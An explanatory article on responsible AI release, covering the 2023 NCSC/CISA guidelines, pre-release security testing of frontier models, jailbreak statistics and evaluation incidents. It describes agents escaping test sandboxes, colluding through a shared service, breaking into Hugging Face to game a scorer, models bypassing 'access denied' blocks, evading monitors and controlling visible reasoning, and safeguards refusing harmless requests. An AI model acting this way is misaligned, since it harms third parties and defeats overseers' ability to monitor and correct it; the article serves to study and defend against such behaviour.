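# Responsible Release of AI Models: Security Assessment Before Publication and Secure Default Configurations

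## What does it mean to release an AI model responsibly?

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to perform tasks such as answering questions, writing software or producing images. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the organisation that built it, whether a few partners or everyone. Release exposes the model to attackers and lets strangers use its capabilities. In 2023 security agencies from 18 countries asked organisations that build AI to test a model's security before releasing it, and to deliver it with settings that protect people who never change them. The request had no legal force, though some governments have since passed binding laws. In 2026 much of the argument over release concerns models that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software.

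### The guidelines of November 2023

*Guidelines for secure AI system development* appeared on 27 November 2023. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the work and developed the text with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Twenty-one other agencies and ministries joined them, according to NCSC's announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. They came from every G7 country and from others including Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the guidelines cover, contributed to the drafting.

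Earlier that month Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where governments and companies discussed the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. In the NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W presented the guidelines as the cyber-security complement to a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. CISA stressed in its own notice that the guidelines apply to all types of AI systems, not only the frontier models that the summit focused on.

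*US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, a Reuters article by Satter and Bartz, described the agreement as non-binding and most of its recommendations as general. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told Reuters that the agreement was valuable because so many countries affirmed that AI should not be only about cool features and "how quickly we can get them to market".

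The guidelines address the "provider", which NCSC and CISA define as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A hospital that builds a triage tool on another company's model and offers it under the hospital's name is therefore a provider, just as OpenAI is. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. Both duties appear in the deployment section, under the headings "Release AI responsibly" and "Make it easy for users to do the right things".

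### Testing first, and an order of preference for settings

NCSC and CISA ask providers to release models, applications or systems only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as benchmarking and red teaming. Benchmarking means running a model through a fixed set of tasks and scoring the results, so that testers can compare models. In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to make the system fail. The agencies also ask providers to be clear with users about known limitations and the ways a system is likely to fail.

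The agencies set no pass mark and appoint nobody to judge whether an evaluation was effective, so in practice the provider decides. They do make clear that one round of testing is not enough for the life of a product. Changes to data, models or prompts can change how a system behaves, so the agencies want providers to treat major updates like new versions.

The second heading concerns settings. Every new setting, in the agencies' view, needs weighing: what does the business gain from it, and what security risk does it add? Together with a passage in the part on design, this yields an order of preference:

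1. The provider builds the most secure setting into the system as "the only option".
2. Where users do need a choice, the default is "broadly secure against common threats". The agencies call this "secure by default": the system protects its user from the start, without the user having to change anything.
3. Riskier capabilities stay off until the provider has explained them and the user has chosen to switch them on.

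A coding assistant could have protections that nobody can turn off, defaults that users can change, and features that stay off until someone enables them. For example, it might always encrypt its connection to the provider's servers. It might ask before deleting a file unless an experienced user relaxes that default. It might be unable to run commands on a company's live servers until an administrator reads a warning and enables that feature.

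The standard is qualified by the words "broadly" and "common", so a default can meet it and still fail against a skilled attacker targeting a particular victim. The agencies also ask for measures that add expense or inconvenience for the provider, including automatic updates by default and high-quality security logs at no extra charge.

### Why the provider carries the responsibility

The simplest case involves two parties, a provider who builds and maintains the system and a user who types something in and gets something back. NCSC and CISA observe that this case is becoming uncommon. A bank may buy a customer-service assistant from a software firm, which rents the underlying model from an AI developer, which trained it partly on data from elsewhere. The bank's customers, at the end of that chain, cannot inspect any of it.

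The agencies base their argument on this imbalance. They write that users typically lack the "visibility and/or expertise" to understand, evaluate or address the risks of the systems they use. These users include members of the public and companies that build somebody else's AI component into their own product. The agencies therefore argue that the component's supplier should be responsible for security. If the supplier cannot remove a risk, it should tell those further down the supply chain what risk they are accepting and advise them on using the component securely.

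The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, and a setting that is harmless in a tool for writing birthday poems may be dangerous in a hospital. The agencies partly address this problem by applying the principle at every link in the supply chain, so the software firm is both a user of the model and a provider to the bank. They also leave some duties to users and ask providers to state plainly which ones. They concede that the approach "requires significant resources" throughout a system's life, but expect it to prevent costly redesigns later.

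### Models, systems and published weights

A safeguard (any measure that prevents or limits harmful use or behaviour) may belong to either an AI model or the product built around it, though people often use "model" and "product" interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, the model keeps that training when someone uses it outside the system. Content filters, monitoring and rules about who may hold an account are part of the system, so they are missing when someone uses the model alone. A test of the finished chatbot therefore reveals little about how the bare model would behave.

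The form of release determines whether anyone can obtain the model by itself. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the provider controls. Users reach the model over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The provider can watch for misuse, tighten a filter quickly or withdraw the model. In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after launching them, and later restored it.

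When a provider publishes the weights of an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter them. (Open source is a stricter term that also implies access to things such as code and training data, and the freedom to use them for any purpose.) OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two such models, warns that determined attackers could fine-tune them (train them further on other data) until the refusals disappeared, and that OpenAI could neither add new protections nor "revoke access". OpenAI called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems, and some of them would have to add safeguards that OpenAI's own products already include.

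The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA fit hosted models better than downloaded ones. They are written primarily for providers whose systems rely on external APIs or on models hosted by an organisation. A provider can enforce settings on a hosted service but can only set defaults in a downloaded model, because whoever runs the model can change them.

### Two meanings of "security"

In its older sense, security means protecting the AI system from attackers. NCSC and CISA mainly meant this. According to them, an attacker might take unauthorised actions, extract sensitive information, or make the model perform worse. One method is data poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting the data a model learns from. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them. The victim is usually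 the system's user or owner.

The other meaning is protecting the world from what the system can do. The AI may be working perfectly, and the victim may never have used it. The British government adopted this sense in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit fraud. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

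Specialists have not settled the vocabulary either. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, security means resilience to technical interference, while safety covers malicious misuse and malfunctions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes dividing the two by intent, so that accidents fall under safety and deliberate attacks under security. It illustrates the difference with two ways of checking that a message has arrived intact. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, reveals damage from a noisy line, but a forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum. Stopping the forger takes a code that depends on a secret key. The comparison shows why a system that copes well with ordinary mistakes may still fail against an adversary. The two sources classify misuse differently. If a criminal tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code, that is a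 security failure under Lin and colleagues' definitions and a safety failure under the international report's.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for nearly all the requests that the safeguards would otherwise block. Jailbreaking is both an attack on the system and a means of using its abilities against somebody else. Many providers defend against jailbreaks with classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block or redirect the harmful ones.

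The 2023 text addresses the wider meaning only briefly. NCSC and CISA ask providers to apply controls against malicious use and to consider the effects on wider society if an AI component misbehaves, but they place safety tests "out of scope". A provider could follow their advice on evaluation, show that its model resists tampering and theft, and release it without checking whether the model would help someone attack a power company. "Security assessment" now commonly has a broader meaning, which covers how people can attack or misuse the model, what harm the model might cause by its own actions, and whether its safeguards work.

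### Release decisions in 2026

For the most capable models, the wider meaning of responsible release now dominates. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Anthropic said that models of this class excel at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and it wanted stronger safeguards before offering such abilities to everyone. In June it judged the safeguards ready and launched one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to selected organisations. The Mythos 5 release is an example of restricted access, in which the provider checks who the users are and what they want the model for. When the next versions followed in November, Anthropic's *Claude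 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) stated that Fable's safeguards are what allow the company to offer it to all users.

This arrangement still resembles the order of preference in the 2023 guidelines. Members of the public can use only the protected version, but the last step has changed. The guidelines let users switch on a riskier capability once they understood it, which makes sense when the risk is mostly their own. When the danger falls on third parties, the user's consent can't justify it, so the provider checks the user instead.

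In June, the heads of six security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They expect new zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker and therefore unpatched, and they wrote that secure-by-default "must become standard practice". All six agencies had endorsed the 2023 guidelines, but this time they were addressing the leaders of organisations in general, most of which do not build AI.

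Developers commonly tie release decisions to capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Before publishing its open-weight models, OpenAI checked the larger one against its thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations and AI self-improvement, and concluded that it reached none of them. Providers of hosted models usually report such checks in a system card, their own public account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Outsiders may do part of the testing, as the UK AI Security Institute did on Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic itself decided to release that model and published the announcement justifying the decision.

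## What is tested before a model is released?

An assessment of a highly capable model begins with a list of the harms worth testing for. Testers then attack the system, measure what a malicious user could do with the model, try to break its safeguards, and observe how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. They also repeat attacks that worked on earlier models. The last column of this table lists results that would count against release, though the provider decides how much weight to give them.

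| Test | What goes in | What testers measure | What would count against release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Possible attackers, targets and routes to serious harm | Whether each route has a test and a safeguard | A plausible route to severe harm that no safeguard covers |
| Prompt injection | Web pages, e-mails and files containing hidden instructions | How often the model follows them | Injections that repeatedly lead to data theft, payments or deletions |
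| Data poisoning | Training data, and phrases that might trigger planted behaviour | Whether behaviour changes when a trigger appears | A planted behaviour that the provider cannot remove |
| Theft and extraction | Simulated break-ins and large numbers of probing questions | Whether an attacker gets the weights, secrets or enough answers to train a copy | A practical route to the weights |
| Dangerous capabilities | Hard tasks in areas such as hacking and biology, with safeguards reduced | What the model can do at full ability | Ability above a threshold without safeguards to match |
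| Robustness of safeguards | Jailbreak attempts by people and programs | The share that fail, and the effort needed to succeed | A universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact |
| Unauthorised actions | Difficult or impossible tasks, with chances to cheat | How often the model exceeds its permissions | Serious overstepping that monitoring would miss |
| Regression | Jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing | Whether any of them work again | The return of an attack that the provider had fixed |

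OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, along with detailed test results, some of them unfavourable. Most comparisons in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

### The threat model

A threat model describes who might cause harm with a system, whom they would harm, and how. In OpenAI's threat model for Astra's cyber abilities, a malicious user might attack well-protected systems with the model's help, or the model might break into something without being asked. OpenAI examined three possible catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asked how much Astra would reduce the skill, time and money an attacker needs.

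The answers affect what the later tests measure. A user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts, so OpenAI assesses whole campaigns as well as single responses. In biology, it assumes that novices would get stuck mainly in the laboratory because they lack hands-on experience, so its tests of whether Astra could help them consist largely of troubleshooting questions about experiments. If novices would mainly get stuck elsewhere, scores on those questions would be a poor measure of the danger.

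### Attacks on the system itself

Prompt injection matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an e-mail account. Testers plant hidden instructions and count how often the agent follows them. In automated tests by OpenAI, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

An attacker can try more than once, however. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.21% and 15 attempts, this is about 3%. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, tested repeated attempts using 1,810 attacks from its own collection. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. The success rate over repeated attempts matters more to a company whose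 agent reads incoming e-mail, since strangers can write to the agent as often as they like.

Data poisoning is harder to test for. An attacker can tie the planted behaviour to a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and the model will behave normally until the phrase appears. Testers who don't know the phrase can only guess. Much of the defence is therefore to record where data came from and restrict who can change it. A provider that suspects one dataset can also train one small model with it and another without it, and compare them. Data can also cause unwanted behaviour without an attacker's involvement. OpenAI has said it will filter synthetic data (training material that AI systems generate) more strictly because it can introduce or reinforce such behaviour.

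A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can use the model outside the provider's control. An attacker can also extract information without breaking in, either by sending the model many questions and training a copy on the answers or by coaxing it into revealing confidential instructions. To protect Astra against theft, OpenAI says it encrypts saved copies of the weights, limits outgoing network traffic and monitors for attempts to copy the weights, but it gives no score for these protections.

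To test the risk of theft or sabotage by the model itself, OpenAI gave Astra an ordinary coding job in a replica of the company's systems and told it to secretly carry out a second task, such as transferring protected weights or disabling monitoring. A specialised monitor that could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly all the successful sabotage. OpenAI's regular monitoring did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering an alert high enough to summon the security team.

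### Dangerous capabilities

A model that refuses a question may still answer it if someone gets past the refusal. Testers therefore switch off the classifiers when they measure capabilities. Sometimes they use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which largely lacks the trained refusals.

When a model refuses to answer test questions, its score can understate its ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on obscure laboratory knowledge and a warning level of 80%, based on experts' answers. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real ability lies between those figures. After similar adjustments, Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests in this group, and OpenAI decided to treat it as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, the category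 for models that could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. Astra stayed below the warning level on all four tests for the next category, "Critical", which concerns helping experts create new threats.

Other developers use capability thresholds in a similar way. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the Forum, an association of AI developers, has published such a policy and names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

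Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model earns that rating if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human intervention. (An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system has extra protections against attack.)
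- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyber-attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the faulty code, a short description of the flaw and its fix. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for making the engine run code of the attacker's choosing. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark counts the best of five attempts at each flaw, so some of Astra's attempts may have failed.

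Another problem was that Astra's training data could have described the old flaws on which it scored perfectly. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) therefore used a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra still gained control far more often than Sol, while generating much less text. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted, and OpenAI began reporting them to the engine's maintainers.

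Benchmarks start from a known flaw. To test whether Astra could manage without one, OpenAI's experts had it attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but gave it no technical hints. Astra could run up to 64 assistant agents at once. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

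Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for several developers, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical calls for "many" hardened systems, while the expert tests OpenAI describes in detail cover two. The Critical rating therefore involved some judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. The rating allows release but requires stronger safeguards, including during development, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release while it prepared them.

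### Breaking the safeguards

A model's refusal rate depends heavily on who wrote the attacks. OpenAI used other AI systems to write jailbreaks and tested them on the model without the classifiers that protect the product. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. This comparison somewhat favors Astra, because the attacking systems had designed their prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had learned to resist more than one attacker's methods.

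OpenAI then attacked the model and its safeguards together. Its red team could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which ordinary attackers cannot see. The company estimates that one part of this work used 200,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and added protections against them.

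Four outside firms also tried to jailbreak the model and received feedback on which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that OpenAI counted as serious. A serious jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable, because some jailbreaks degrade a model's answers so badly that a criminal couldn't use them.

Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it considered dangerous, up from 66.2% for Sol. But Astra also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

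### Actions that nobody asked for

An agent may use a password it finds, or get around a block, because that is the quickest way to finish its job. To test for this, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted easier decoy targets in the surrounding test equipment. Attacking a decoy would have produced an answer, but the decoys were outside the assignment. According to OpenAI, Sol targeted decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the experiment used only two kinds of decoy and one unusual kind of task.

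Astra behaved less well in other tests. When a message such as "access denied" blocked an office task, it looked for a way around the block in 19% of trials, compared with 64% for Sol. The UK AI Security Institute simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not tell how the model would act on real systems.

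The tests also found that Astra is harder to monitor. Providers look for signs of misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra's was generally shorter and less revealing than Sol's. Testers also told the models to reason in a particular way, for example without using certain words. In passages of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model that can control its visible reasoning could use that ability to hide misconduct. OpenAI treated this as a serious trend but released Astra anyway, citing its better behaviour in other tests.

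### Old attacks and the default product

Retraining a model or adjusting a classifier can reintroduce a vulnerability that the provider had fixed. Regression tests catch this by rerunning old jailbreaks. OpenAI found no material regressions in Astra. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench.

OpenAI ran those replays on Astra together with its safeguards, so the results come fairly close to describing the product, but most of the well-known figures don't. The published ExploitBench results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted cyber defenders. With ordinary access, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. The 91.5% refusal rate is for the model alone, without the classifiers that the product adds as a further barrier. The decoy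 tests also ran without active cyber safeguards.

A test of office work comes closer to what customers get. OpenAI gave its models ambiguous instructions in simulated e-mail, sales and project software, where they had many opportunities to make mistakes. By default, its agents receive rules about when to stop and ask the user for approval. With those rules, 3.0% of Astra's trials and 8.0% of Sol's ended in an outcome such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak. Without them, the figures were 3.4% and 18.8%. The rules thus made little difference to Astra but prevented more than half of Sol's failures. Testers would have missed this difference if they had examined only one configuration.

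### When a test causes harm

Capability tests give a model powerful tools and a difficult goal while removing some of its safeguards. In July 2026, one such test harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found flaws in a shared software service, exchanged messages through it, reached the internet and then broke into parts of Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol and none from Astra.

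Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the source of the intrusion, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI later established that its agents had also downloaded four private code repositories.

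METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation called ExploitGym, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed in their messages. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join in. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

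They concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could pass the answers off as legitimate. About 700 agents took part. They had no need to hide how they had obtained the answers, because OpenAI's scorer did not check this.

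OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In late June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests four days later. OpenAI already had software that checked models' chains of thought but had not applied it to these evaluations. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

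OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The first three happened in or through test environments run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it on, so Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise.

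In one case the model identified its target as real and carried on, while in another a newer model stopped after doing so. Anthropic regards the cases mainly as operational failures and warns against inferring a trend from so few. Whether the failures were operational mattered little to the organisations affected. The two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

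Both companies have since changed how they test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical account, high-risk code must now run on isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a restricted service that stores copies of web material. OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought in every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to halt whole categories of evaluation at once.

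Models of Astra's class must now pass tests for unauthorised behaviour before OpenAI's staff can use them, because the July agents did their damage long before any release. For Astra's capability tests, OpenAI used a revised ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. When it resumed outside testing, it added a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the action runs and alert a person, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

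### What a small provider should test

A small company that builds a product on someone else's hosted model can't repeat most of this work. It usually has no version of the model with reduced safeguards, and it would need secure facilities to test one. The model's developer is responsible for measuring whether the model can attack a browser or help make a weapon. The small company is still the provider of its own product and should evaluate that product before release.

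A company that uses a model through an API should not assume that the developer's test results apply to its own setup. In experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. API customers write their own instructions and often their own software. OpenAI's monitoring also differs between services. It checks for unauthorised actions by Astra on most of them, but not on Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces. For some requests to another interface, it can alert the customer but cannot pause the task automatically.

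The 2023 guidelines contain no checklist of tests. Take the example of an assistant that reads customers' e-mails and can issue refunds. The guidelines' general advice and the results above suggest the following tests:

- Put harmless test instructions into every kind of material the assistant reads, including attachments and web pages, and see whether it acts on them. Repeat each attack many times, with variations.
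- Try to make it reveal its private instructions, its access keys or another customer's records. Remove any access that it doesn't need for its work.
- Find out who can alter the documents it relies on, and check what it does when one of them contains a false refund policy.
- Give it tasks that it cannot finish, such as a refund on a locked account. It should stop or ask for help. The instructions should state plainly what is off limits, since that made a large difference in the UK institute's tests of Astra.
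- Check that it asks for approval before large refunds, and that an e-mail claiming to come from a manager does not count as approval.
- Run a sample of ordinary requests to see how often the developer's safeguards interrupt legitimate work. Some tasks that OpenAI's monitor stops through the API cannot be resumed.

The company should keep these cases and run them again whenever it changes the instructions, connects a new tool or moves to a new version of the model.

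## How much can a clean test result prove?

A thousand failed jailbreak attempts do not prove that a model's safeguards have no flaws, though one success would prove that a flaw exists. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a check on whether the model did the right thing when given "a specific input". Testers can try thousands of inputs, but users can write an unlimited number, and attackers look for the ones that testers have not tried.

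A clean result does limit how common a flaw can be, and a simple rule gives the limit.

### The rule of three

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the luckier a provider would have to be to see no successes. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

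Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* independent attempts without a success, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. It could still be about 3% after 100 failed attempts, and about 0.3% after 1,000.

If the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of tests of that length would come out clean. This is where the 95% comes from, and it doesn't imply a 95% chance that the model is safe.

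### A thousand hours against Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. If every hour were equally likely to produce one, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 3 per 1,000 hours, so attackers who spent 10,000 hours could expect to find up to 30.

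They may need only one. The table shows what different true rates would mean, again assuming that all hours are alike.

| Average time to find a universal jailbreak | Chance that 1,000 hours find none | Expected number in 10,000 hours | Chance of at least one in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 hours | 5% | 30 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 3,333 hours | 74% | 3 | 95% |
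| 10,000 hours | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 0.1 | 10% |

A model in the third row would pass a 1,000-hour test about three times in four, but 10,000 hours of attack would almost certainly break it. To show with 95% confidence that attackers would need at least 10,000 hours on average, Anthropic would have needed 30,000 hours of testing without a successful attack.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows that most of this evidence is indirect. The 1,000 hours are an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts in a public contest, where participants attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself produced no jailbreaks of any kind in 2,000 submissions.

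The rule of three puts the success rate in the private contest below 0.15% per submission. Its 2,000 submissions would amount to 20 hours of work at the public contest's pace of about 100 attempts an hour, so the result would be compatible with one success every seven hours. This conversion is rough because the private contestants may have worked more slowly. Still, there was far less direct evidence about Fable 5 than the 1,000-hour figure suggests.

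A clean result can be misleading if the task is too hard for the model, because every jailbreak will then fail, however weak the safeguards are. Anthropic guarded against this by choosing tasks that its earlier models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed jailbreak would suggest that the safeguards had worked.

### Why hours of attack are not alike

The figure of 30 could be too high. Skilled people enter these contests, and an hour of their work may achieve as much as many hours of an ordinary criminal's. A criminal also risks losing an account after suspicious requests. Once the provider learns of a jailbreak, it can change the safeguards, so the later hours of an attack may be less productive than the first.

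An estimate based on the bounty could also be too low. Participants could not reach the model through its programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a sign of significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

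Attackers also build on their earlier work, so a team that spends a week on one idea can get further than a hundred people who each spend an hour on the same obvious tricks. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, had already found a way past an earlier version of the safeguards and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. The testers could then use Opus 4.8, protected by Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The method did not work for all tasks, so it did not count as universal.

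The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several steps of an attack with tools, but could not reliably get it to finish a long task. The institute cautioned that these were interim results. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the hours it spent do not measure how strong the safeguards are.

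Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. It said that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make any that remain so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. According to the system card, Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

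This is a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak exists", and testers can check part of it by measuring the time and skill a successful attack takes. The rest depends on how quickly Anthropic notices a jailbreak and repairs the safeguards, which a contest to find jailbreaks doesn't measure. The argument is stronger for mass misuse than for a single attack, because an intruder who needs only one working exploit may finish before anyone reacts.

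The choice of attacks matters as much as the number of hours. Another of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests. Even if those 30 were a random sample of all techniques, about 10% of the rest could still work, by the rule of three. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security vendor 0DIN had 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The count of 11 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. It is compatible with the bounty's result because a jailbreak can work without being universal.

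### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A statistical limit applies only to what the testers measured. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. For example, a low score on a test of a dangerous ability may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

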